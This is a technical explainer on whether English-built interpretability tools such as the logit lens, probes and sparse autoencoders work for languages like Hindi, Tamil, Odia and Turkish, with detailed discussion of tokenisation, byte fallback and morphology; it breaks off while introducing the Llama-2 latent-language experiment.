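# Do interpretability tools built on English work for morphologically rich and non-Latin-script languages?

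## What the tools do and what they assume about language

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Anyone with access to the model can inspect every number inside it, but the numbers are unlabelled. Interpretability tools turn these internal states into claims a person can check, such as "by layer 20 the model favours the word *flower*" or "this direction marks past tense". Researchers use such claims to study how models handle grammar and facts, and to look for signs of unsafe or untruthful behaviour.

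Researchers built and tested most of these tools on English text. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of translation in Google's Gemma models, describes the field as "largely English-dominant" and adds that little work checks whether a finding keeps its meaning in another language. Hindi, Tamil, Arabic and Serbian differ from English in how they form words, how they write them, or both. A strange result on one of these languages may mean that the tool has failed or that the model handles the language differently.

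### One greeting in English and Hindi

OpenAI's model announcement *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) includes a short greeting in twenty languages. In the English version, the speaker says hello, gives its name, says it is a new type of language model and adds that it is nice to meet you. The Hindi version begins नमस्ते, मेरा नाम (*namaste, merā nām*, "hello, my name") and says much the same. The English and Hindi versions each have seventeen words, counting by spaces.

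Before a model receives text, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are units from a fixed list (the vocabulary). A token can be a word, a piece of a word, a character or a single byte. OpenAI's older tokeniser splits the English greeting into 27 tokens and the Hindi one into 90. The tokeniser that came with GPT-4o splits them into 24 and 31.

From here on, the same machinery processes both texts. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, set out the steps for Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta. The model looks up one vector for each token; in the smallest Llama-2 that vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this case. Each layer adds a correction to the vector at every position, which it computes from that position and all earlier ones:

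$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

The vector $h_i^{(j)}$ is the hidden state for token position $i$ after layer $j$. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding matrix $U$, which has one row for each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into the model's predicted probabilities for the next token.

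At the English word *name*, a good model ends up assigning a high probability to *is*. When seventeen Hindi words take 90 tokens, most positions fall inside a word, where the model has to predict the next fragment. A researcher who wants to know what the model represents at *nām* must first choose among several hidden states.

### Five tools

The logit lens comes from a blog post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, *interpreting GPT* (2020). It takes the hidden state from a middle layer and applies the unembedding matrix at once, as though the remaining layers did not exist:

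$$p_i^{(j)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(U h_i^{(j)}\right)$$

The tokens with the highest probabilities show what the hidden state resembles at that depth. The method needs no training.

The logit lens depends on the middle layers using the same coordinates as the last one. They tend to, because each layer only adds to the hidden state, but nothing guarantees it. nostalgebraist points out that a model could perform the same computation while rotating its vectors at every layer, and the lens would then print nonsense. Something like this happens in practice. Belrose, Ostrovsky, McKinney and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens gives no plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Their GPT-Neo example uses an English passage, so the language of the text is not necessarily what garbles a readout. To fix the problem,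 their tuned lens puts a trained correction in front of the unembedding matrix.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict a property they have labelled, such as the tense of a sentence or the truth of a statement. If the probe does well on new sentences, the hidden states contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can extract. This does not show that the model uses the information, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, warns against assuming that it does.

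A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained on a large collection of hidden states. It approximates each hidden state as a constant vector $b$ plus a weighted sum of directions called features, $h \approx b + \sum_k a_k f_k$, where most of the weights $a_k$ are zero. Its dictionary typically contains 16 to 128 times as many features as the hidden state has coordinates. Researchers label a feature from the text that activates it or the tokens it promotes.

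The other two tools change the model's computation. Activation patching replaces an internal state in one run with the corresponding state from another run and measures the change in output. Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of France and another for the capital of Japan. If copying a single state from the second run into the first changes the answer from *Paris* to *Tokyo*, that state carried information about which country the prompt named. A steering vector $v$ is a direction that researchers add to hidden states to change the model's behaviour, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$. Researchers often compute $v$ by averaging the hidden states over prompts that show a behaviour and subtracting the average over prompts that show the opposite.

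Each of these tools can be biased towards English in a different way. The logit lens can only output tokens from the model's vocabulary. A probe depends on the language of its labelled sentences, and a steering vector on the language of its prompts. Patching needs two prompts whose token positions correspond, which is easy to arrange when *France* and *Japan* are one token each and harder when one name takes four tokens and the other seven. An SAE depends on the mix of languages in its training text. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) states that without balanced multilingual training text, the features of cross-layer transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs, lean towards the dominant languages.

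### Word formation and script

A morphologically rich language marks much of its grammar by changing or extending the word, where English would add separate words. The Turkish version of OpenAI's greeting ends *tanıştığımıza memnun oldum*, where the English has "nice to meet you". Its first word comes apart as follows:

| Piece | Contribution |
|---|---|
| *tanı-* | know, recognise |
| *-ş-* | each other |
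| *-tığ-* | turns the verb into a noun: "having done" |
| *-ımız-* | our |
| *-a* | to, at |

The literal meaning is that the speaker was pleased "at our having got to know each other", and one word expresses the whole quoted phrase. Linguists call a language agglutinative when it builds words this way, by joining pieces that each have their own function. *BHARATI* (2026), a project on tokenisers for Indian languages, classifies Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam as agglutinative and describes Hindi's system of word endings as moderate.

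Languages can be morphologically rich in other ways. In the Serbian *kućama*, "to the houses", the ending *-ama* marks both plural and case, and can't be split into a part for each. The Arabic words *kitāb* (book), *kutub* (books) and *kātib* (writer) share the root k-t-b, with different vowels between the consonants. A tokeniser can only cut a string into consecutive stretches, so it can't isolate that root.

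Even when a word divides cleanly into meaningful pieces, tokenisers usually split it elsewhere, because they choose their pieces by how often strings occur. In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) tested nine tokenisers on Hindi and Marathi words that earlier researchers had divided into meaningful pieces with the help of language experts. At most 35% of any tokeniser's cuts inside words fell on a boundary between those pieces. The hidden state of a single Hindi token therefore often corresponds to a string of letters with no meaning of its own.

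Languages also differ in script. An alphabet, such as Latin or Cyrillic, has letters for both consonants and vowels. Arabic script belongs to a related type that usually leaves out short vowels. In an abugida, each consonant letter has a built-in vowel, which the writer changes by adding a sign. In Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, क is *ka*, कि is *ki* and कु is *ku*. Tamil script works the same way. In a logographic script, a character stands for a word or a meaningful part of one, such as the Chinese 花 for "flower".

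Morphological richness and script vary independently. Turkish has long words with many parts, written in Latin letters, while Chinese has almost no word endings and thousands of characters. The same Serbian words can be written in Latin or Cyrillic. Experiments that compare English with, say, Tamil change both the script and the grammar, and usually the amount of training text as well. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cautions that a feature that seems to mark a language may instead track its writing system.

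### What English makes easy

English text mostly satisfies four conditions on which the tools depend. One is that a word takes one or two tokens. In *BrahmicTokenizer-131K*, Shravan (2026) counted 1.24 tokens per word for English with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and 16.78 for Odia, a language of eastern India with its own script. The logit lens decodes one position at a time, so it works best when a whole word fits into a token. For this reason, Wendler and colleagues searched Llama-2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words whose English translations are also single tokens, and kept 139. For such words, the lens directly gives the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English translation, but a language whose words are split into many tokens has very few of them.

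The tokens must also be readable. *IndicDBBench* (2026) is a benchmark that asks models to turn questions in Indian languages into database queries. With Llama's tokeniser, the same questions average 35 tokens in English and 259 in Tamil, where each token covers an average of 0.79 characters. Many of the Tamil tokens are bytes that encode only part of a character, so a Tamil reader could not recognise them. A lens that ranks one of these bytes first may be faithful to the model, but a person cannot interpret the result.

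Languages also differ in how much training text is available. English made up 89.7% of the text Meta used to train Llama-2, while German made up 0.17% and Chinese 0.13%. Even these small shares are large in absolute terms (the Chinese portion came to 2.6 billion tokens), and Llama-2 handles both languages. But when text is scarcer, the model learns less about the language, and researchers have less text and fewer labelled examples for fitting probes and SAEs.

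The last condition is that the model's vocabulary covers the language. GPT-2, the model on which nostalgebraist first tried the logit lens, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which nostalgebraist described as "mostly English words". Mistral-Nemo's tokeniser has about 131,000 tokens, but Shravan found that none are from the Odia script, so every Odia character becomes three byte tokens. The logit lens therefore cannot print an Odia letter as its top token for that model, whatever the hidden state contains.

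All four conditions concern the particular model as much as the language. Arimbur and colleagues found that the same sentences need 4.78 times as many tokens in Hindi as in English with GPT-4's tokeniser, 1.57 times as many with GPT-4o's, and 1.14 times as many with that of Sarvam-1, a model built for Indian languages. A warning about Hindi based on GPT-4 may therefore not hold for Sarvam-1.

### Three meanings of "transfer"

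"Transfer" means different things in different papers on interpretability across languages. For a tool that needs no training, it means that the tool's output is still accurate in the new language. The logit lens, for example, transfers to Hindi if its top tokens reflect what the Hindi hidden states contain about as well as they do for English.

A harder test for a trained tool is zero-shot transfer, in which someone fits the tool on English and then applies it to Hindi without refitting. The tool can fail even when the hidden states hold all the relevant information, because the model may store that information along a different direction in Hindi than in English.

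Conclusions, too, may or may not transfer between languages. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* takes an SAE feature that triggers translation and tests whether it still has that effect when the language of the prompt, the source text or the output changes. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) addresses the same kind of question about the mechanisms behind sentence structure. This evidence extends beyond English, but *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* says that results from Italian and the other languages studied so far do not support conclusions about all low-resource or morphologically diverse languages.

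A tool can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. Suppose researchers train a probe for past tense on English, and it performs at chance on Tamil. They then train a new probe on Tamil sentences, and it finds tense in the same middle layers where the English probe found it. The conclusion that the model works out tense in its middle layers still holds, even though the English probe did not transfer.

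### Tool error or a real difference

In the Tamil example, someone who stopped after the English probe failed might have concluded that the model does not represent tense in Tamil. That would have been a tool error, a false reading caused by the tool. The other possible explanation for such a reading is that the model does something different in Tamil and the tool measures this accurately. The two explanations can overlap, since a model that stores tense along another direction in Tamil does differ in that respect. They can be separated by asking whether the specific claim drawn from the reading is true of the model.

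In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) tested 21 models with four measures of how far a model shares its internal representations across languages. One measure gave 0.03, close to the minimum, for both OPT-6.7B and XGLM-4.5B. Outside evidence showed that this score was accurate for OPT but wrong for XGLM. OPT's developers trained it almost entirely on English, and its scores on the other measures were also low, whereas XGLM's developers trained it on thirty languages.

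Two kinds of evidence showed that the measure's near-zero value for XGLM was misleading. First, after training on English examples of five tasks, XGLM scored an average of 0.55 on the same tasks in other languages, much nearer to the multilingual BLOOM-7.1B (0.60) than to OPT (0.41). Second, the way the measure works explains the low value. It keeps only the directions in which hidden states vary most, then looks for clusters in them. XGLM's variation is spread over more than a thousand directions, which leaves no compact space for clusters, so the value stays near zero however much the model shares across languages. High values were no more reliable. In BLOOM-7.1B and several other models, the measure kept only two directions. Probes could not identify the language from those two, but they identified it 96 to 99% of the time from the discarded directions.

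The ten test languages included Arabic, Russian and Turkish but none from India, and all ten have plenty of text. The ranking of these measures may therefore not hold for Odia, though the method of checking them should still work.

Refitting the tool, the most common response to a bad reading, is weaker evidence than it looks. Panchal, Varshney and colleagues (2026), in *Indic-TunedLens*, call the failure of interpretability tools on Indian languages "a projection problem", which is the tool-error explanation in two words. They trained a lens on ten Indian languages and English, and its readings matched the model's final predictions at earlier layers than those of the logit lens. But the training objective rewards exactly that match. Wendler and colleagues declined to use a trained lens in their own study for this reason: if the middle layers really did lean towards English, the training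 would hide it. An improvement after refitting is thus what both explanations predict. (Heavy fragmentation, at least, is an unlikely culprit here. The model was Sarvam-1, with its 1.14 ratio for Hindi.)

Other comparisons distinguish better between possible causes. If refitting helps English just as much, the original problem was not specific to Indian languages. Serbian can be written in two scripts without changing the wording, so comparing the two versions of a sentence separates the effect of script from that of grammar, although the model as well as the tool then receives different tokens. Researchers can also intervene on the model. If a lens shows an English word in the middle of a Hindi computation, they can alter that component of the hidden state and see whether the Hindi output changes accordingly. Zhang and colleagues rank such causal tests above lenses and probes as evidence,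 but caution that an intervention can itself create artefacts.

The easiest way to check whether an odd result comes from the tool or the model is to look at the model's ordinary behaviour. If a model answers Tamil questions correctly but a probe finds no trace of the knowledge, the probe may be at fault. If the answers are also bad, the problem may lie in the model itself. In *IndicDBBench*, every model tested lost more accuracy, relative to English, on the languages that needed more tokens, with a correlation of 0.59 across 24 pairs of model and language. Languages that need many tokens also tend to have little training text, so the correlation does not prove that splitting text into more tokens caused the loss. It does mean that the languages on which a tool is most likely to give wrong results are also the ones on which the model is most likely to behave differently, so a single odd result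 in Tamil may have both causes.

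## How scripts and word forms are cut into tokens

Computers store text as bytes, almost always in an encoding called UTF-8. An English letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic or Arabic letter two, and a Devanagari, Tamil or Chinese character three. Programmers write each byte as a pair of symbols from 00 to FF, so the Hindi letter क (*ka*) is E0 A4 95. If a tokeniser has no token for क, the model receives the letter's bytes split across more than one token.

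### Byte-pair encoding

Most tokenisers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a compression algorithm. Developers run it on a large sample of text before they train the model:

1. Start with a vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes, and treat the sample as a long sequence of them.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs.
3. Add the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and replace the pair with that token throughout the sample.
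4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the vocabulary reaches the chosen size.

The tokenizer then applies the same merges, in the same order, to new text. In English, *t* and *h* merge early, *the* soon follows, and thousands of common words end up as single tokens. In Hindi, one of the first merges joins E0 and A4, the first two of the three bytes in every basic Devanagari consonant. Later merges can complete the letter and build syllables and words, but Hindi pairs compete with English pairs for places in the vocabulary. If the sample is mostly English, the vocabulary fills up while Hindi is still split into small pieces.

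Researchers measure the result as fertility, the average number of tokens per word, which is what Shravan counted for English and Odia.

Before merging starts, a step called pre-tokenisation uses a fixed rule to cut the text into chunks called pre-tokens, usually at spaces and punctuation. BPE then merges only within a pre-token, so it cannot create tokens that span several words. *TokSuite*, a study of how tokenisers affect model behaviour (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of *New York*, which can never become one token with most tokenisers, however often it occurs. GPT-2's rule also splits *we'll* into *we* and *'ll*, but such cuts do little harm in English.

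### Why vowel signs break words

GPT-2 splits text into words with a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. It defines a word as `\p{L}+`, one or more characters that Unicode classes as letters. Unicode classes the vowel signs of an abugida as combining marks, not letters, because they have to attach to a consonant. A match therefore ends at a vowel sign, and the sign falls into the same leftover category as punctuation.

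*Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) gives the example of नेपाली (*nepālī*, "Nepali"), which has six characters: the consonants *na*, *pa* and *la*, each followed by a vowel sign. GPT-2's pre-tokenization pattern splits the word into six pre-tokens of one character each. The pattern `[\p{L}\p{M}]+`, which accepts marks such as vowel signs as well as letters, keeps the word whole.

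BPE can't repair the damage, however much Nepali the sample contains. Regmi and colleagues state this as a bound. Let $P(s)$ be the sequence of pre-tokens for a text $s$, and $T(s)$ the sequence of tokens. Then

$$|T(s)| \geq |P(s)|$$

because every merge happens inside a pre-token, so each pre-token leaves at least one token. Dividing the number of pre-tokens by the number of words therefore gives a floor for fertility, and anyone can compute it by running the pattern over some text, without training a tokeniser.

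Regmi and colleagues found the problem while building a tokeniser for Nepali and English. It needed about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word, which looked like a shortage of data, but adding more Nepali did not change the number. They later tested this properly by raising Nepali from 5% to 95% of the sample. Tokens per word fell only from 4.84 to 4.76 with the letters-only pattern, compared with a drop from 1.97 to 1.47 when the pattern included marks.

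They then trained pairs of tokenisers for five languages. The two members of a pair differed only in the pattern:

| Language | Floor, letters only | Measured, letters only | Measured, letters and marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.30 | 3.36 | 1.32 |
| Bengali | 4.65 | 4.73 | 1.50 |
| Nepali | 4.67 | 4.78 | 1.58 |
| Tamil | 6.76 | 6.85 | 1.77 |
| Malayalam | 7.34 | 7.48 | 2.11 |

The letters-only tokenisers were all within 2.2% of their floor, so the pattern alone almost determines the result. The results in the last column are somewhat better than they would be for a general-purpose model, because half of each sample was in the target language, a far larger share than such a model's data would contain.

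Regmi and colleagues counted pre-tokens in translations of the same sentences into 26 languages. The letters-only pattern produced more pre-tokens in all 17 abugidas, from 1.47 times as many in Tibetan to 9.02 times as many in Thai. It made no difference for Latin, Cyrillic, Hangul (the Korean alphabet) or Han (Chinese characters). Turkish *ş* and Serbian *ћ*, for example, are single letters with their own codes.

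Thai has the highest ratio, 9.02, because it has no spaces between words. The repaired pattern leaves chunks of about 24 characters, so the ratio compares fragments with something closer to phrases. The letters-only pattern fragments Tamil more than Thai, cutting it into 73 pieces per 100 characters, compared with 37 for Thai. Tibetan has the lowest ratio because both patterns cut at the dot between its syllables.

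Arabic has a ratio of only 1.08, because modern Arabic prose leaves out the short vowels. When Regmi and colleagues restored the vowel signs in a sample sentence, the ratio rose to 6.50. Scripture, poetry and teaching materials often include these signs. A researcher who checks a tool on Arabic news and then applies it to the Qur'an may therefore be working with very different tokenisation, even though the language and script are the same.

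Of 1,345 of the most-downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, 63.3% still use the letters-only pattern. Many of these models only ever handle Latin script, so the figure measures exposure to the problem rather than how often it occurs in use. Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 have letters-only patterns, GPT-4o's tokeniser accepts marks, and the Gemma-2 and Sarvam-1 tokenisers don't use letters to decide where to cut. DeepSeek-V3's tokeniser also accepts marks but still produces 4.29 tokens per Nepali word, so accepting marks doesn't guarantee short sequences.

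Llama-3 uses 3.76 tokens per Nepali word, below the minimum of 4.67 that GPT-2's pattern allows, because its own pattern allows one non-letter at the start of a run of letters. A vowel sign can therefore join the consonant after it. *Nepālī* becomes four pieces, roughly *n*, *ep*, *āl* and *ī*, instead of the six that GPT-2's pattern produces, but every cut separates a consonant from its own vowel.

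These cuts also affect how well a model predicts text. Regmi and colleagues trained small models of 268 million parameters, and the one with the repaired pattern predicted unseen Nepali text 4.43% better than the letters-only model for the same computation (measured in bits per byte, which doesn't depend on how the text is split). Part of this gain came from fitting more text into the same number of tokens. A letters-only model trained on the same text, using 1.59 times the computation, was still 0.65% worse, but each condition had only one training run, so a gap that small could be chance. If an interpretability tool gives worse readings on Nepali with a letters-only model, the reason may therefore be that the model itself is worse at Nepali.

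### When the vocabulary has no letters for a script

Llama-2's tokeniser starts from characters instead of bytes and doesn't cut at vowel signs, but its vocabulary has only 32,000 entries and lacks many of the world's characters. It uses byte fallback for missing characters, representing each one as its UTF-8 bytes with 256 tokens reserved for the purpose.

Pramod (2026), in *Efficiency Measured in English*, measured the effect with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model that uses Llama-2's tokeniser. The test covered 400 sentences in each script:

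| Script | Share of the script's characters in the vocabulary | Tokens per word | Byte tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 50% | 1.34 | 0% |
| Devanagari | 30% | 6.67 | 9.6% |
| Tamil | 26% | 11.32 | 19.7% |
| Kannada | 2% | 22.60 | 89.4% |
| Telugu | 1% | 21.04 | 91.2% |
| Odia | 0% | 18.02 | 93.6% |

The Latin figure looks low only because Unicode lists many rare Latin characters. If the tokeniser spelled every Odia character in bytes, fertility would be 18.1, almost exactly what Pramod measured. The remaining 6.4% of the Odia tokens are spaces, digits and punctuation. None of the other 93.6% corresponds to a word, a part of a word or even a letter.

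The usual check for a failing tokeniser does not detect this problem. Developers measure how often the tokeniser produces a special "unknown" token, which older tokenisers substitute for anything they can't represent. TinyLlama's unknown-token rate is 0% for every script Pramod tested, including Odia, because byte fallback can represent any character as a sequence of bytes.

Low fertility can also mislead. Google's older multilingual model mBERT has no byte fallback and no Odia letters, so it turns most Odia words into one unknown token each. Its fertility is therefore 1.10 on Odia, lower than its 1.32 on Latin script, but 87.9% of the Odia tokens are unknown tokens, which discard the original text. Studies that report fertility should also report the shares of byte tokens and unknown tokens.

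Pramod tested tokenisers, not what models can do with their output. Splitting a word into bytes preserves its information, so a network can in principle learn that a certain sequence of six bytes is the Odia word for "house". The 93.6% figure is therefore evidence of what a single token can show, but it is little evidence of what the hidden state contains once the model has read the whole word.

These problems can be avoided. MuRIL, a Google model with a vocabulary of 197,000 tokens built for Indian languages, needs between 1.23 and 2.26 tokens per word on every script in the same test, with about a fifth of TinyLlama's parameters. *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages* (Brahma, Karthika and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of building such vocabularies for 17 languages in 11 scripts. BPE preserved the boundaries between meaningful parts of words less well than Unigram,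 an algorithm that starts with a large set of candidate pieces and discards the least useful. Standardising each script's spelling conventions first also improved tokenisation. Vocabularies built from clusters of languages led to better results on practical tasks than a single joint vocabulary.

Two models that handle Hindi equally well may therefore differ greatly in how many of their tokens a person can interpret, which matters when choosing a model to study.

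### One letter in three scripts

The letter *ka* exists in most Indian scripts, and its bytes follow a regular scheme:

| Script | Letter | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Devanagari | क | E0 A4 95 |
| Bengali | ক | E0 A6 95 |
| Tamil | க | E0 AE 95 |

Unicode arranges the major Indian scripts in parallel, so corresponding letters often end in the same byte. The middle byte tells the scripts apart, and the last byte picks out the letter within the script. The first byte, E0, identifies neither the script nor the letter, because it can begin 2,048 different codes, including those for the letters of Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Odia, Thai, Lao and Tibetan.

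If a logit lens gives E0 as the top token at layer 15 of a model translating into Hindi, the readout at that depth identifies neither the letter nor the language. If the next position shows A4, 64 codes remain possible, all in Devanagari. Only a third position can show that the letter is *ka*. The byte 95 is also ambiguous on its own, because it ends *ka* in Bengali and Tamil too and occurs inside unrelated characters.

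Tokenisers that merge bytes can produce tokens that begin or end partway through a character. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) shows how GPT-4's tokeniser cuts the opening of the *Rigveda*, अग्निमीळे (*agnimīḷe*, "I praise Agni"). The nine characters become twelve tokens, only two of which are complete characters, both vowel signs. One token contains a whole combining mark plus the first two bytes of the following *na*. Software normally displays a token that isn't valid text as a replacement character, �, so a logit-lens chart for this word would be full of them.

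Cyrillic fares much better. In another example from Firestone and colleagues, Qwen3's tokeniser cuts the Serbian words *Град градила* (*grad gradila*, "city" and "built") into *Г*, *рад*, *г*, *рад* and *ила*. All five tokens are readable, but *рад* is also the Serbian word for "work", and unlike a �, it gives no sign that part of a word is missing. A researcher who saw it at the top of a lens readout could easily conclude that the model was representing the concept of work when it was partway through spelling "city".

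### Consequences for layer-by-layer analysis

Unreadable tokens already influence which models researchers use in their examples. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) studies how models choose between scripts, mainly in Llama-3.1 and the Aya models. But its example of a logit-lens chart, in which a model rewrites the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, comes from the older Llama-2-13B. According to a footnote, this is because Llama-2's tokeniser has single tokens for Devanagari characters, while Llama-3's breaks them into byte-level pieces that make the chart hard to read.

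Llama-3's tokeniser nevertheless produces fewer tokens per word. It produces 3.76 in the Nepali test by Regmi and colleagues, while Llama-2's produces 6.67 on Pramod's Devanagari sentences. The comparison is rough because the texts differ, but it shows that fertility (tokens per word) is a poor guide to how readable a lens will be.

Partial readability can also bias what people notice. In a Llama-3 chart, Latin-letter tokens are legible but many Devanagari tokens are not. Someone looking for English or romanised Hindi in the middle layers will spot every instance, while the Devanagari alternatives appear as �. Using a program to count tokens reduces this bias, provided the researcher decides in advance how to classify stray bytes. The sequence E0 A4 can safely count as Devanagari, but E0 alone can't be assigned to any script.

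Byte tokens can also inflate agreement scores, which record how often a lens's top token matches the model's final prediction, because some bytes are very easy to predict. In Odia, every letter begins with the byte E0, followed by AC or AD. With TinyLlama's tokeniser, 93.6% of Odia tokens are bytes and each letter has three, so about 31% of all tokens are E0. A lens that detected only that another Odia letter was coming could match the model on those tokens. If it also predicted the middle bytes correctly, it would reach about 62% agreement without identifying any letters.

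This is a calculation rather than a measurement, and a real lens will also get some of the final bytes right. Still, 62% agreement on Odia would mean something very different from 62% agreement on English. The same effect can distort claims about depth. Easy bytes probably settle in early layers, so an average over all tokens could wrongly suggest that the model finishes processing Odia at an earlier layer than English. Scoring only the last byte of each letter removes most of the problem.

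Comparing hidden states at matching token positions in English and Odia sentences makes no sense, because the fifth token in English is usually the fourth or fifth word, while in TinyLlama the fifth token in Odia may be the middle byte of the second letter. Averaging hidden states over all positions is also a problem, because it gives a word with twenty tokens twenty times the weight of a word with one.

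A common remedy is to use the last token of each word, because the model has processed the whole word by then. This works better, but in Hindi the last token may be a vowel sign or a byte, and its hidden state is also used to predict the next token. Studies that score whole words with a lens also need a rule for combining several tokens, and the choice of rule can change the results.

Researchers cannot match prompts in different languages on every measure of length at once. TinyLlama can take in 2,048 tokens, which is about 1,528 words of English or 91 of Kannada. A Kannada prompt with the same content as an English one is many times longer in tokens, so the model has to carry information over a greater distance. If a probe does worse on the Kannada prompt, that distance may be the reason.

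### Does morphology have an effect of its own?

Turkish has no vowel signs and few unusual letters, but its long words take several tokens each. If a probe performs worse in Turkish than in English, the cause could be word formation, the number of tokens or the amount of training text. Most of the evidence for separating these causes comes from studies of how well models predict text, and that evidence is disputed.

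Language models tend to perform worse on agglutinative languages such as Turkish than on fusional ones, where a single ending carries several meanings, as *-ama* does in Serbian *kućama*. Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, confirmed this with 1,989 small models in 252 languages, each trained on a single language with matching numbers of tokens. The gap remained after they controlled for model size, amount of data and language family. They then tested three possible causes.

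One was that tokenisers cut agglutinative words in the wrong places. Arnett and Bergen chose one boundary per word, such as the one between *book* and *-s*, and counted how often a tokeniser cut there. Across 22 languages, it did so for 66.3% of agglutinative words and 53.3% of fusional ones, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Another possible cause was inefficient tokenisation. Agglutinative languages needed 3.5% more tokens for the same text, but the number of tokens did not predict how well a model performed. (A measure of how evenly a tokeniser uses its vocabulary explained a small part of the gap.)

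The last possible explanation was the amount of training text. The same number of bytes holds less content in a language that needs three bytes where English needs one, a disparity called the byte premium. To account for this, Arnett and Bergen used the Goldfish models, whose developers had given each language extra text to make up for its byte premium. Agglutinative languages still had a higher average perplexity (a measure of prediction error), at 143.6 against 132.6, but the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.077). Arnett and Bergen concluded that unequal data explains the gap and that no language is harder to learn because of its morphology.

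Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux dispute that conclusion in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025). The Goldfish models differ from the earlier ones in tokeniser, vocabulary size and languages as well as amount of text, so any of these changes could have narrowed the gap. Only three languages appear in all of Arnett and Bergen's tests. A p-value of 0.077 is also weak evidence that there is no difference, because if there were none, a gap at least this large would turn up only about once in thirteen repetitions.

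They also object to testing one boundary per word. Under that test, splitting *gathered* into eight separate letters gets a perfect score because one of the cuts falls before *-ed*. Agglutinative words also have boundaries between their suffixes, which tokenisers miss more often. In Finnish words with at least three parts, the tokeniser found 37% of the boundaries after the stem and 20% of those between suffixes.

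Longer words take more bytes, so the byte premium partly measures morphology. Correcting for it by giving Turkish more text may therefore remove some of the effect that the comparison is meant to find.

Poelman and colleagues suggest that the next token is harder to predict in languages where a word can continue in more ways and the odds among those continuations are more even. In speeches from the European Parliament, a token had on average 2.1 different neighbours within words in English and 7.1 in Finnish. The researchers have not yet tested their explanation against the performance of trained models. If they are right, even a perfectly accurate lens would show lower probabilities for its top token in Finnish than in English, so such a difference would not by itself show that the lens had failed.

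Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) survey this literature in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* and treat morphology as an interaction effect, in which the same kind of word formation can look harmful with one tokeniser or training budget and nearly harmless with another. The performance gap becomes much smaller when researchers equalise segmentation and data. This seems the most defensible reading of the evidence, though some effect of morphology may remain, and the criticisms by Poelman and colleagues apply to some of the underlying studies.

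In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) tested the effect of changing only the tokeniser by training 123 models with 54 tokenisers on 31 languages. Changing the tokeniser affected prediction in every language by more than the random variation between training runs, and the effect tended to be larger for languages with less training text (a correlation of −0.52).

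The study's scores are in bits per byte, so comparisons make sense only within a language. A script with three bytes per character spreads the same content over more bytes, which builds large differences between languages into the unit. Language identity accounts for 99.4% of the variation in scores, but for this reason the figure isn't evidence that tokenisers hardly matter. The results also don't show whether script or scarce data makes a language sensitive to its tokeniser, because the two go together in the sample.

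Giving neglected languages a larger share of the tokeniser's training sample didn't reliably help either. When Meister and colleagues shifted the sample towards languages with little training text, prediction in those languages got worse. This is consistent with the Nepali result, where the repair removed forced cuts, but researchers can't assume that the tokeniser with more room for a language will lead to the better model of it.

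Running the same interpretability tool on models that differ only in their tokeniser would help show whether tokenisation affects its results. Altıntaş and colleagues have released fourteen models that come close to this, trained on English, Turkish, Farsi, Italian and Chinese. If a probe for tense works equally well on Turkish in all fourteen, fragmentation is not what limits it. If the results vary, the number of tokens is an obvious possible cause, though not always the right one. In Serbian, for example, token counts do not explain how many sparse features the Latin and Cyrillic versions of a text share. The fourteen models also differ in how much text they were trained on. Each was trained on about 100 billion tokens, which is about 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level model and 471 gigabytes for the one with Gemma-2's tokeniser.

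## Reading the middle layers without training: logit-lens studies

The logit lens needs no training, so a researcher can apply it to a Hindi or Arabic prompt as easily as to an English one. Most studies of non-English prompts with the lens test whether a model uses English as an intermediate step when it reads and writes another language. The model's "latent language" is the language whose tokens the lens shows in the middle layers.

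Wendler and colleagues started this debate with a study of Llama-2. They wanted to test claims like one in a 2023 news report, which said that a chatbot thinks in English and translates into Estonian at the last moment. They used all three sizes of the model, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and 32, 40 and 80 layers respectively. Llama-2's training text is overwhelmingly English, so an English stage should be easy to find if one exists.

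### The Llama-2 experiment

Many tokens belong to several languages (*an* is a word in English, French and German), so a readout of arbitrary text is hard to assign to one of them. Wendler and colleagues instead wrote prompts with one obvious next word, in three formats:

- **Translation:** the prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives *fleur* and leaves the Chinese side open.
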